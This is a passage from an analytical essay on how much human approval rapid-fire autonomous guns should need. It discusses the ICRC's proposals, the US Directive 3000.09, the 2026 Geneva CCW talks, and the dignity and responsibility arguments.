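But in the same statement, ICRAC says that weapons such as Phalanx and C-RAM may be acceptable for defence against military objects. It reasons that they repeat a small set of programmed actions from a fixed base, in uncluttered surroundings, while somebody watches and can shut them down. It also urges caution about expanding their role. The depot's turret has a similar job but is a borderline case, because friendly forces fly small drones too, whereas friendly missiles rarely fly at their own ships.

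Horowitz and Scharre think this standard would arguably rule out even the sling. They ask only that a person make an informed decision, with enough information to judge whether it is lawful, and that the weapon be tested and its operator trained. None of these conditions specifies how much a single approval may cover. In their example of a squad sent into a building, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to fire. All of them exercise some control, and each is responsible for their own part.

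At the depot, the same reasoning would divide control among the commander who put the gun there, the officer who switched it on and the operator who approved the group. This is how armies work in practice, but the three could each assume that somebody else has checked for friendly drones. Horowitz and Scharre say that relying on others must not become blind trust, but their conditions include no way to prevent it.

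The two standards lead to different results mainly for missiles and other fast targets. On a street, the results would often be the same, because an officer who activates a gun for the night can't know enough about who will walk past to judge whether shooting them would be lawful.

Noel Sharkey, who chairs ICRAC, is stricter about the operator's role. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he accepts at most the top two of the five levels of control. At the top level, which is the ideal, a person knows the situation and picks the target. At the second, the person chooses among the software's suggestions, which could be acceptable if they have time to deliberate, though a ranked list may tempt them to pick the first target. Sharkey rejects the other three levels, including those at which a person only approves the software's target or can only veto it.

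The case against simple approval rests partly on an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, who tested an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

Sharkey argues against giving a person only a brief chance to veto an attack, because people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, in which they suppress doubt and invent a story to fit what they see. Someone who expects fighters may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. A veto also treats silence as consent. This reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians when their status is in doubt, because they die unless somebody objects in time.

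The argument about silence is convincing when the targets are people, but much weaker when they are missiles, because a missile is never a civilian. If Sharkey's ranking were applied to every gun, it would forbid the automatic mode of Phalanx, which ICRAC had been willing to tolerate. It would also forbid the approvals that Bullfrog's operators give, unless the software offered them a real choice of targets.

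### A different standard for each task

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, avoid this problem by not setting a single standard. They propose that, by default, a person must choose the target, with or without suggestions from software. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that set the minimum human involvement based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

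They would let a person merely approve the machine's choice if planners had already mapped the targets, or if the weapon operated somewhere without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. They would allow supervision with a veto only for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx. A weapon that roams in search of targets, learns or operates in a swarm is harder to predict, so it should stay closer to the default. They would not let the weapon choose its targets unless the limits on space and time are so tight that people have in effect already chosen them.

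They illustrate that last condition with missiles. If someone fires a salvo at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the missiles allocate the tanks among themselves, the person has chosen the targets. If someone instead marks an area on a map and the missile searches it for tanks, the missile selects the target. Britain's Brimstone missile originally worked only in the second way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

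For the depot's turret, this means the operator should approve a group as a closed list, such as "those seven drones", so that a person chooses the targets. Approving "anything that comes from the east in the next minute" would set only an area and a time, and would include an eighth drone that turned out to be friendly. Software can easily enforce a closed list because it already tracks each drone separately.

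Amoroso and Tamburrini's standards for human control vary, but their three reasons for involving a person stay the same. The person should catch failures before they harm civilians, be accountable for the result, and make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about human life. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they also justify the strict default on the grounds that nobody can predict very well how these weapons will behave. An unfamiliar weapon therefore starts under the strictest rule, and states relax it only by agreement.

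This is probably the most useful of the proposals for guns, because the same M240 may need a veto in one place and a human choice of target in another. But states would have to negotiate each exception, which could take years while the software changes every few months. The word "defensive" is also ambiguous. A turret that guards a checkpoint is defensive, but it faces approaching people rather than incoming shells, so the exception should depend on what the gun can select as a target, not on what its owners say it protects.

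### Command instead of control

Some military writers would replace control with command. In *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that detailed control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. They take Devitt's term "meaningful human command" but base it on mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how.

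Their worked example is an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but its message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and the example presents this as a success.

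That outcome is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the patient, but it would be alarming for a gun. Suppose the commander has allowed the turret to fire only at drones inside a certain arc, the link fails, and a drone appears just outside the arc. If the turret may relax its limits to serve the commander's wider aim, it could fire at that drone, so the limits are no substitute for approving each shot. A gun that loses its link should keep to its limits or stop firing, even though an enemy could exploit this by jamming the link.

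Human command is still a useful model because it requires the commander to state in advance what the gun is for, how much risk is acceptable and when the gun must refer a decision to a human. A good order for the depot might include all three. The model is weak where it compares the gun to a human subordinate, who can recognise that an order no longer fits the situation and refuse it.

Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that there is little point in having an autonomous weapon if a person has to authorise every engagement, and that designers and the planners who decide where to use the weapon also exercise control. In Trabucco's fictional scenario, a drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

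Trabucco reasonably uses the scenario to ask about the planner who allowed such strikes. The scenario also shows how much depends on what a weapon does when nobody answers its request for approval. If the drone had held its fire, the operator's hesitation would have saved six people, though enemy fighters might have escaped. Planners have to set this default for every unit of approval. Firing without an answer may be right when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, but it's very hard to justify when the target is a person.

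### Seven people on a street

In another example, the turret is at the end of a street, and its software marks seven people 250 metres away as armed. At that distance, a five-round burst from the hypothetical gun used earlier hits a person about 92% of the time, so the example allows two bursts per person. Firing takes about five seconds, and swinging and checking take seven. If the operator again has thirty seconds, 18 are left for decisions.

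| One approval covers | Decisions | Time for each | What can happen before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 70 | 0.26 s | Almost nothing, but the operator has no time to look |
| A burst of five | 14 | 1.3 s | Someone close to the line of fire steps into it |
| One person | 7 | 2.6 s | The person falls or drops the weapon, and the gun fires again |
| All seven people | 1 | 18 s | Any of them surrenders, or someone else walks between them |
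| The whole watch | None at the time | As long as needed beforehand | Seven people appear whom nobody has ever looked at |

The operator has more time for each decision than with the drones, but also needs far more. The software relies on "proxy indicators", as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls them, such as contours, features and gestures, and the operator has to work out what they mean. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. To find the wolf, the operator has to search the part of the picture that the software has not marked.

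How the screen presents the odds may matter too. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to "95% likely to be an enemy" than to a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians. The operator can't tell from either figure how likely a mistake is when one approval covers several people. If the software is right about each person 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the seven people is the wrong person.

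The thirty seconds are also much less of a constraint on the street. The operator has to stop the drones before they hit the depot, but has no such deadline with seven people carrying rifles who aren't shooting at anyone, and can wait, call a colleague or do nothing. If one of them is shooting at soldiers, the operator has to act quickly, but only against that person. The operator can select the shooter, fire five rounds and look again before firing more.

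When the target is a person, one approval should therefore cover about one burst at most. Requiring approval for each burst adds little burden, because few people need to be shot in any half-minute, and looking again before the next burst may save someone who has dropped their rifle.

### When limits can replace repeated approval

Limits work by making it easier to predict what a gun will do after a person has switched it on. The number of wrong engagements to expect is roughly

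harmless objects that enter the area × the chance that the software marks each one as a target.

Suppose 100 birds and friendly drones pass the depot every hour, and the software mistakes one in a thousand for an attack drone. If nobody intervenes, the gun will fire at the wrong thing about once every ten hours, or 72 times a month. Limiting the watch to two hours reduces the expected number to 0.2. Grounding friendly drones during the watch or using a better sensor reduces it further.

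**Place.** A firing arc keeps the gun from engaging targets over a village, but its bullets can land far beyond the targets. An M240's bullets can fly about 3.7 kilometres. If the turret engages drones out to 800 metres, the ground at risk within the arc is more than twenty times the area it searches for targets. Whoever sets the arc has to check all of that ground for people.

**Time.** A time limit works if the person can forecast what will happen before it runs out. An officer can know which friendly aircraft are due in the next two hours, but nobody can know this for the next month. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. They worry that civilians may come into view long after anyone last checked for them.

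**Target type.** The ICRC considers limits on target type workable mainly for objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A weapon that listens for a particular type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But software could identify an ordinary truck perfectly and firing on it could still be unlawful, because a civilian truck borrowed by soldiers is a lawful target only while it helps their military effort.

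**Number of rounds.** A cap on rounds limits the damage when the other limits fail, but it can also leave the depot exposed. If each round has a one-in-twenty chance of bringing down a drone, independently of the others, stopping seven drones takes 140 rounds on average. A gun capped at 140 rounds would stop with at least one drone still flying about 45% of the time, compared with about 12% for a cap of 200. The higher cap seems reasonable, especially if the operator can release more rounds with one press. A gun that has fired 200 rounds without finishing may well be badly aimed or tracking the wrong thing, so it makes sense for someone to check it at that point.

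For drones at an isolated depot, these limits together can replace approval of each target, as long as someone keeps watching and can switch the gun off. This stops working when conditions change too fast to forecast, or when the sensor cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

With people, both problems arise at once. The ICRC notes that a person's status can change within seconds and that the signs are ambiguous even to governments. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Someone stealing weapons from a base may be an ordinary thief, whom the law protects from attack, or may be helping the enemy, which makes them a lawful target while they do it.

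Tighter limits don't solve this. Cutting the watch from two hours to ten minutes reduces the number of people who pass, but each of them can still surrender in two seconds. A fence may keep civilians out, but the soldiers inside it can still be wounded or give up. A five-round cap forces a pause, which helps only if a person uses it to look before the gun fires again.

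## What do current rules and the Geneva talks require?

American policy and the main proposals that states discussed in Geneva in 2026 call for people to judge a planned use of the weapon beforehand and to limit its targets, area and running time. They don't require a person to approve every round, and they mostly don't require approval of every engagement either. They differ most on guns that select people as targets. American policy allows such guns after an extra review, the Red Cross wants to ban them, and the text that government experts adopted in September 2026 contains no specific ban.

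### The American directive

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said at the UN that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people can exercise judgment without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who switches on Phalanx in open water could therefore meet the requirement without approving any targets.

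The directive comes closest to regulating individual engagements in its testing rules. Tests must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, the weapon must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no limit in seconds or rounds, so a turret that has chased a weaving drone for 20 seconds might have to do this, but only if somebody had intended a shorter engagement.

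Senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people, are exempt if they are defending a crewed base, or the crewed ship or vehicle that carries them. The attacks they defend against must leave very little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. Phalanx fits this description almost exactly. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are also exempt.

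| Use of the gun | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship, in automatic mode against missiles | The gun, under supervision | No |
| A turret at a crewed base, against a mass drone attack | The gun, under supervision | No |
| The same turret, built so that it can engage only what an operator selects | The operator | No, even if the target is a person |
| The same turret, selecting people at the base's fence | The gun | Yes |
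| The same turret on a vehicle that hunts enemy trucks | The gun | Yes, because this isn't local defence |

The exemptions remove only the senior review, so a defensive gun still needs a legal review and realistic testing. The directive requires more officials to examine guns that select people first, but doesn't prohibit them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Once such a gun is in service, the directive doesn't require more frequent approval for human targets than for drones, although the reviewing officials could require it.

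The defensive exemption is less convincing over a city than at sea because it depends only on what the gun targets, not on where the missed rounds land.

The directive is internal policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress or other countries. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 could change any of these provisions.

### The Red Cross's proposals

The ICRC can't make law, but governments give its views on the laws of war unusual weight. According to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for regulation to ensure human control over the rest.

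JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable weapons as those whose operators can't foresee the outcome of using them. The ban on such weapons probably wouldn't cover a well-tested automatic gun, because the gun's overall scatter is predictable even though the path of each round isn't. It would more likely cover a gun whose software keeps learning after it is switched on, or one untested in surroundings like those where it will be used.

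The ban on targeting people would have a much larger effect. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed wording that would bar states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the description that a weapon's software compares with its sensor data. Under this wording, an autonomous M240 that selects people would be illegal on a street, at a border and even inside a fenced military zone, however short its bursts.

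The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals, and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort under human rights law.

If an operator selects each target, the weapon isn't autonomous and the ban doesn't apply. A soldier could still mark a person on a screen and let the computer fire a long burst. The proposal therefore regulates who may select a person as a target but leaves the number of rounds to the ordinary rules on precautions.

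For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature. That would rule out objects such as a civilian bus temporarily carrying soldiers, because a weapon might hit the bus after it had gone back to carrying civilians.

This limit would be easy to apply to a Shahed, which has no civilian use. A small camera drone from a shop is harder to classify. If soldiers use it for scouting, it resembles the bus, because civilians fly the same model. A strict reading would forbid an autonomous gun from engaging it, although shooting down small drones is a main purpose of turrets like Bullfrog. An operator could still select the drone, so the limit might in practice require an operator to approve each engagement with this kind of target.

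The ICRC's 2021 position also called for limits on how long, over what area and at what scale a weapon operates, so that people can exercise judgement about a specific attack. The ICRC accepts that one decision can cover several strikes, so these limits don't require a person to approve each target. But they would make it hard to justify leaving a gun on for a month under one order.

### Human control in the Geneva text

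The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting "elements" that aren't binding but could go into a new instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a later preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

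The quotations below come from an earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December. The experts revised it several times before September, so it is a better guide to their approach than to their final wording.

The draft defines an autonomous weapon much as the American directive does. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained just before the group adopted the final version that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. On that reading, Phalanx counts as autonomous even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. Bullfrog would also count if it can fire without approval, even if its users have agreed never to let it do so.

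The chair also made almost the same distinction as the directive, between a specific group of targets, which people must have selected themselves, and a category from which the system selects targets. An operator therefore selects the targets by approving "those seven drones", but lets the gun select them by approving "any attack drone".

The draft's main sentence on control is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with the law. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the September text affirms the need for "meaningful human control", but the December draft doesn't contain that phrase. "Context-appropriate" is close to the American "appropriate levels" and equally flexible. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations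 in 2025 whether the term would allow control to be more indirect, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

One of the draft's practical measures is to limit "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". That limit makes sense only if a weapon may carry out at least one engagement, and probably several, without human approval. The drafters are therefore very unlikely to have meant that a person must approve each target, let alone each round.

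| Measure in the December draft | Likely effect on a rapid-fire gun |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of engagements | Caps targets but not rounds. Phalanx could fire all 1,550 rounds at one object in a single engagement |
| Limit the area and duration so that people can anticipate and control the effects | Users would have to consider where missed rounds land, which for an M240 may be 3.7 kilometres away |
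| Stop the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person | The gun could correct its aim during a burst, but not widen its firing arc or add a type of target |
| Make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it deactivates itself | A fixed burst limit would help more than a stop button, since Phalanx fires about 37 rounds in half a second |
| Test it realistically and reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine | Exercises would have to include targets that the software has labelled wrongly |

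These measures would work fairly well for Phalanx at sea, because its users know what it fires at, can set its arc and can switch it off. An autonomous gun that selects people on a busy street would be less likely to comply, mainly because a separate clause prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. But that clause largely restates the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks, and a government that trusted its software could argue that the gun complied.

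The text became weaker in some respects before the group adopted it. In August the ICRC objected that the July version did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. It proposed adding the ban and restoring the limit. After the group adopted the text, campaigners complained that it still did not address weapons designed to strike people.

The December draft also directed states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law. The chair removed a paragraph on these subjects on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but still supported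 the text. Switzerland called the text the minimum basis for moving forward.

Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that its references to control create no new legal standard. In Turkey's view, they should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the clause on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. Other states may read the text more strictly, but Turkey's interpretation fits the clause on the number of engagements and would not restrict the automatic mode of Phalanx.

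### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

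Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure slightly different things, and JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, a weaker commitment than the headline suggests. Even so, the counts point to a clear majority of the CCW's 128 parties.

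The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that the majority supports. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. News reports differ on who blocked the proposal. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while a swissinfo article reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents.

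Russia's argument is reasonable about stray fire, because existing rules on indiscriminate attacks and precautions apply to every gun, whoever or whatever aims it. The rules are much less clear about whether a person must select a human target, or how often someone must check again before the gun fires. A treaty could settle those questions, and most states at the conference wanted to try.

The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" and described it as a mandate to begin drafting. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as an extension of the discussions with no commitment to binding rules. The two descriptions are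 compatible, because the experts' previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". They will now draft the instrument itself, but its legal force is still undecided.

The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the issue to the UN Security Council. The title of her speech states that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

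If the experts produce a binding protocol, it will bind only the states that accept it. Supporters of a ban could also leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stop many countries from buying guns that select people as targets, but it probably wouldn't bind the United States, which makes Phalanx and Bullfrog.

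## Is it morally worse to let a machine direct a stream of fire?

Letting a machine direct a stream of fire is morally worse if the machine picks people as targets, mainly because nobody then looks at a particular person and decides to shoot. If a person has picked the target and the machine only aims, it is hardly worse and may be better. A high rate of fire adds little to the argument from human dignity, makes blame for stray rounds easier to assign, and weakens the argument that machines would do less harm.

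### Should a person weigh each life?

The dignity argument holds that killing someone without a human decision about that person wrongs them, even if the killing is lawful and the machine makes no mistake. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people. He separates this question from whether machines can target properly, which depends on accuracy and the law.

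Heyns's main reason is that whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, and in the abstract, about people they have never seen. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die, and the judge can't consider the individual case.

A human decision also gives the target another chance to survive, because a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have destroyed a damaged Allied bomber but escorted it to safety instead. A machine set to fire whenever the law allowed would have shot it down.

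Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the laws of war. On this reading, the rules on distinction and proportionality oblige a person to consider the lives at stake rather than prescribe a calculation, and an army can't hand that duty to a machine, just as a court can't hand a verdict to a computer program. Asaro wants an "informed and considered human decision" in "each and every use of force".

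Neither argument clearly requires approval of every round. Heyns says that somebody must deliberate somewhere in the process, but "not necessarily" over every release of force. Asaro doesn't specify whether a use of force is a round or a burst. But nobody can deliberate between an M240's rounds, so requiring approval of each one would also make it wrong for a soldier to fire a machine gun by hand.

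The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, is more doubtful about the argument, though he ends up supporting a ban. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to an enemy should be aimed at them as a person. That seems to be missing when a machine picks the target. But an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If using those weapons is compatible with respect, sending out a robot may be too.

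Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but we treat it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks most people see the same contempt in sending a robot to kill. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Eason, 2021), a master's thesis that defends the weapons, cites an international survey in which 62% of respondents opposed them and 21% supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the survey.

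Sparrow admits that this makes the case weaker than critics would like. Public revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar. It is also probably aimed much more at machines that hunt people than at a computer that steadies a soldier's gun.

Rapid fire may strengthen Sparrow's version in one respect. A minigun that fires for another half-second after its first round kills someone puts up to 25 more rounds into or around the corpse, which makes the comparison with mutilation seem less far-fetched. But the comparison applies equally to a soldier who holds the trigger down.

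### The soldier's burst and the battery's shells

The usual reply to the dignity argument is that nobody weighs each life in war. A machine gunner fires at a group of running figures, and an artillery battery shells a trench without knowing who is in it. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) suggests that the dignity argument may romanticise war. Britain suffered nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Battle of the Somme, and American bombers burned much of Tokyo. Horowitz also asks why being shot dead instantly by a machine is worse than being set on fire by a person.

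This reply defeats the claim that somebody must weigh each life separately, but not the weaker claim that somebody must decide on this attack, against these people, at about the time it happens, as the soldier and the battery commander both do.

| | Does someone choose this target now? | Does that person see who is there? | Can someone stop the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with an M240 | Yes | Yes, though poorly at long range | Yes, about seven rounds late |
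| Battery shelling a trench | Yes | Only through an observer or a drone | Yes, but not the shells in the air |
| Operator who picks a person on a screen | Yes | Only what the camera shows | Yes, seven rounds late or more |
| Gun left on overnight to select people | No | Perhaps nobody is looking | Only if a supervisor notices in time |

The battery is the harder case for Heyns, because its crew may not see the target and can't call back a shell. One could respond that shelling people unseen is also disrespectful, and Sparrow notes that such comparisons may make us more uneasy about familiar weapons. But few people would conclude that all artillery is immoral. It seems more plausible that what matters is a recent human decision about a particular target, and that seeing the target improves that decision.

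The length of a burst matters more morally than whether a person or a motor aims the gun. A short burst ends before anyone can react, so a soldier's ability to stop helps only between bursts, when the soldier can see that someone has fallen or raised their hands. An operator who approves one five-round burst at a time keeps this chance to stop, which a soldier largely loses by firing a hundred rounds without looking up.

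Some writers argue that there is a human decision behind even a gun left on overnight. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's position, points out that people write the software, so the choice is between a decision somebody makes live and one somebody made earlier and encoded. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Heyns, who objects that the decision comes too early. The post treats dignity as a separate issue from control, and says that anyone persuaded by the dignity argument could require some human involvement for its own sake.

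Davidovic disputes the point about timing by comparing two cases. In the first, an operator shoots someone who is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. In the second, the operator instructs a base defence system to shoot anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the cases if the information is equally good.

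The argument is sound, but its condition rarely holds when the target is a person. An operator watching the scene can notice that the person with the rocket launcher is limping, has a child alongside or is walking towards the gate with one hand up. Whoever wrote the target description had to think of all these possibilities beforehand. The condition does hold when the target is a missile, because there are no such circumstances to notice.

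Heyns also values the risk a soldier runs, as a sign that the killing is a real emergency. But this risk can't be essential, since requiring it would rule out long-range artillery and armed drones. The weight on the killer's conscience may matter more. Horowitz cites research that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as pilots who fly in the cockpit, so people can feel responsible from far away. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons would erode this sense of responsibility by making killing an authorised routine, which dehumanises those who kill as well as those who die. An operator who picks each target still has to face what they have done, but an officer who only switches the gun on each evening may feel much less responsible.

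The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that more people might die if it is followed. Heyns accepts that a ban on full autonomy might lead to deaths that more accurate machines would have prevented, but would keep the ban anyway, just as the ban on torture holds even if torture would save lives. In a parallel case in 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court based its ruling partly on the passengers' dignity.

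These comparisons are imperfect because the airliner's passengers were innocent, whereas the person in front of the gun may be a soldier whom the other side can lawfully kill. If a machine would kill the same enemy soldiers but fewer children, it is hard to tell the children's parents that the soldiers' dignity came first. Heyns's argument is more convincing where nobody has shown that the machine would save anyone, and nobody has yet shown this for guns that select human targets.

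### Who answers for a death that nobody chose?

According to the responsibility argument, an autonomous weapon can kill someone unlawfully and leave nobody to blame. The programmer didn't foresee the situation, the commander couldn't predict what the weapon would do, and punishing the machine is pointless. Heyns considers the lack of accountability itself a violation of the right to life, because that right requires someone to answer for a wrongful killing.

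Horowitz replies that the weapon is a tool and that armies can hold the commander responsible, as they generally do when a unit commits war crimes. Commanders would then have a strong reason to use the weapon only where they trusted it. But Horowitz concedes that holding the commander responsible may be unfair if the weapon malfunctions through no fault of the commander.

A rapid-fire gun can kill the wrong person because a round strays or because the wrong target was chosen, and the reply is much stronger in the first case. Eason describes a machine-gun crew watching over a market when several enemies appear. The crew has learned how widely its bullets spread, perhaps eight inches at 100 yards and ten feet at 800, so if it fires and kills shoppers on either side, it can't claim to be surprised.

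The same applies to whoever activates a computer-aimed gun. In the earlier example, a 20-round burst from 500 metres had a 30% chance of hitting someone standing a metre from the gunman. Whoever activated the gun did not choose that person's death but did choose to risk it, and could have moved the gun closer, shortened the burst or used another weapon.

A wrong choice of target is harder to foresee than scatter. Software may mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle, to use one of Sparrow's examples. Testers could in principle measure how often this happens, and the officer would then accept a known risk, as with scatter, but could rely on the measurement far less safely. A gun scatters its rounds about as widely in a market as on a test range, while software that hardly ever errs on the range may err often among umbrellas, crutches and tripods.

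Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, people can't be sure what they will attack and why. Sparrow classes Phalanx as merely automatic, although nobody can predict where any one of its rounds will land. Armies have long dealt with uncertainty about the path of a round, and they already know whom to hold responsible for it.

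Armies could reasonably divide responsibility along the same lines. The officer who switches the gun on controls its arc, ammunition and burst length, and should answer for where the rounds go. That officer can't inspect the software, so the people who tested and approved it should answer for how well it recognises targets in the kind of place where the army uses it. Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is, so armies would have to assign these duties to named people before the gun fires.

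Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, but this is also true of ordinary weapons. The inquiry into the Lohatla accident found a broken part and no human negligence, and Horowitz notes that nobody was personally held accountable after a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. He asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard than ordinary weapons. Heyns thinks they should, because we also expect airlines to be safer than car drivers.

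Requiring a person to approve every shot could make blame less fair. Asaro argues that an operator who must decide quickly, under stress and without enough information may be "no better than an automaton", and that it is irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position. An operator who pressed "approve" 140 times in thirty seconds could easily be blamed for one wrong press, even though the designers had made a proper decision impossible.

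### Would machines do less harm?

The outcome argument is about how many people die, not about dignity. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose case Sparrow sets out in detail. Arkin expects robots eventually to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot can take more risks to confirm a target, because losing it costs only money. It may have better sensors and combine information faster, and it doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. Arkin also proposes an "ethical governor", software that would block any action the rules forbid.

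Arkin compares the robot with real soldiers, who often behave badly, rather than with a perfect soldier. Sparrow objects that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemies can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three. We expect soldiers never to kill civilians this way, because they are free not to.

For accidental deaths, Arkin's standard seems better. No gunner firing unguided rounds can be sure of never hitting a bystander, so we have to compare how often different gunners hit one. But Sparrow is right that a commander who sends out a machine knowing that it can't recognise civilians is negligent, even if careless soldiers would have killed more of them.

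Sparrow also doubts that the governor would work. Whether a killing is murder depends on intention, legitimacy and context, and software can't apply such concepts reliably. Having the robot refer doubtful cases to a person doesn't solve this, because recognising them takes nearly as much judgement as deciding them. However, Sparrow accepts that machines may do well, perhaps better than people, against submarines, aircraft and tanks in areas without civilians.

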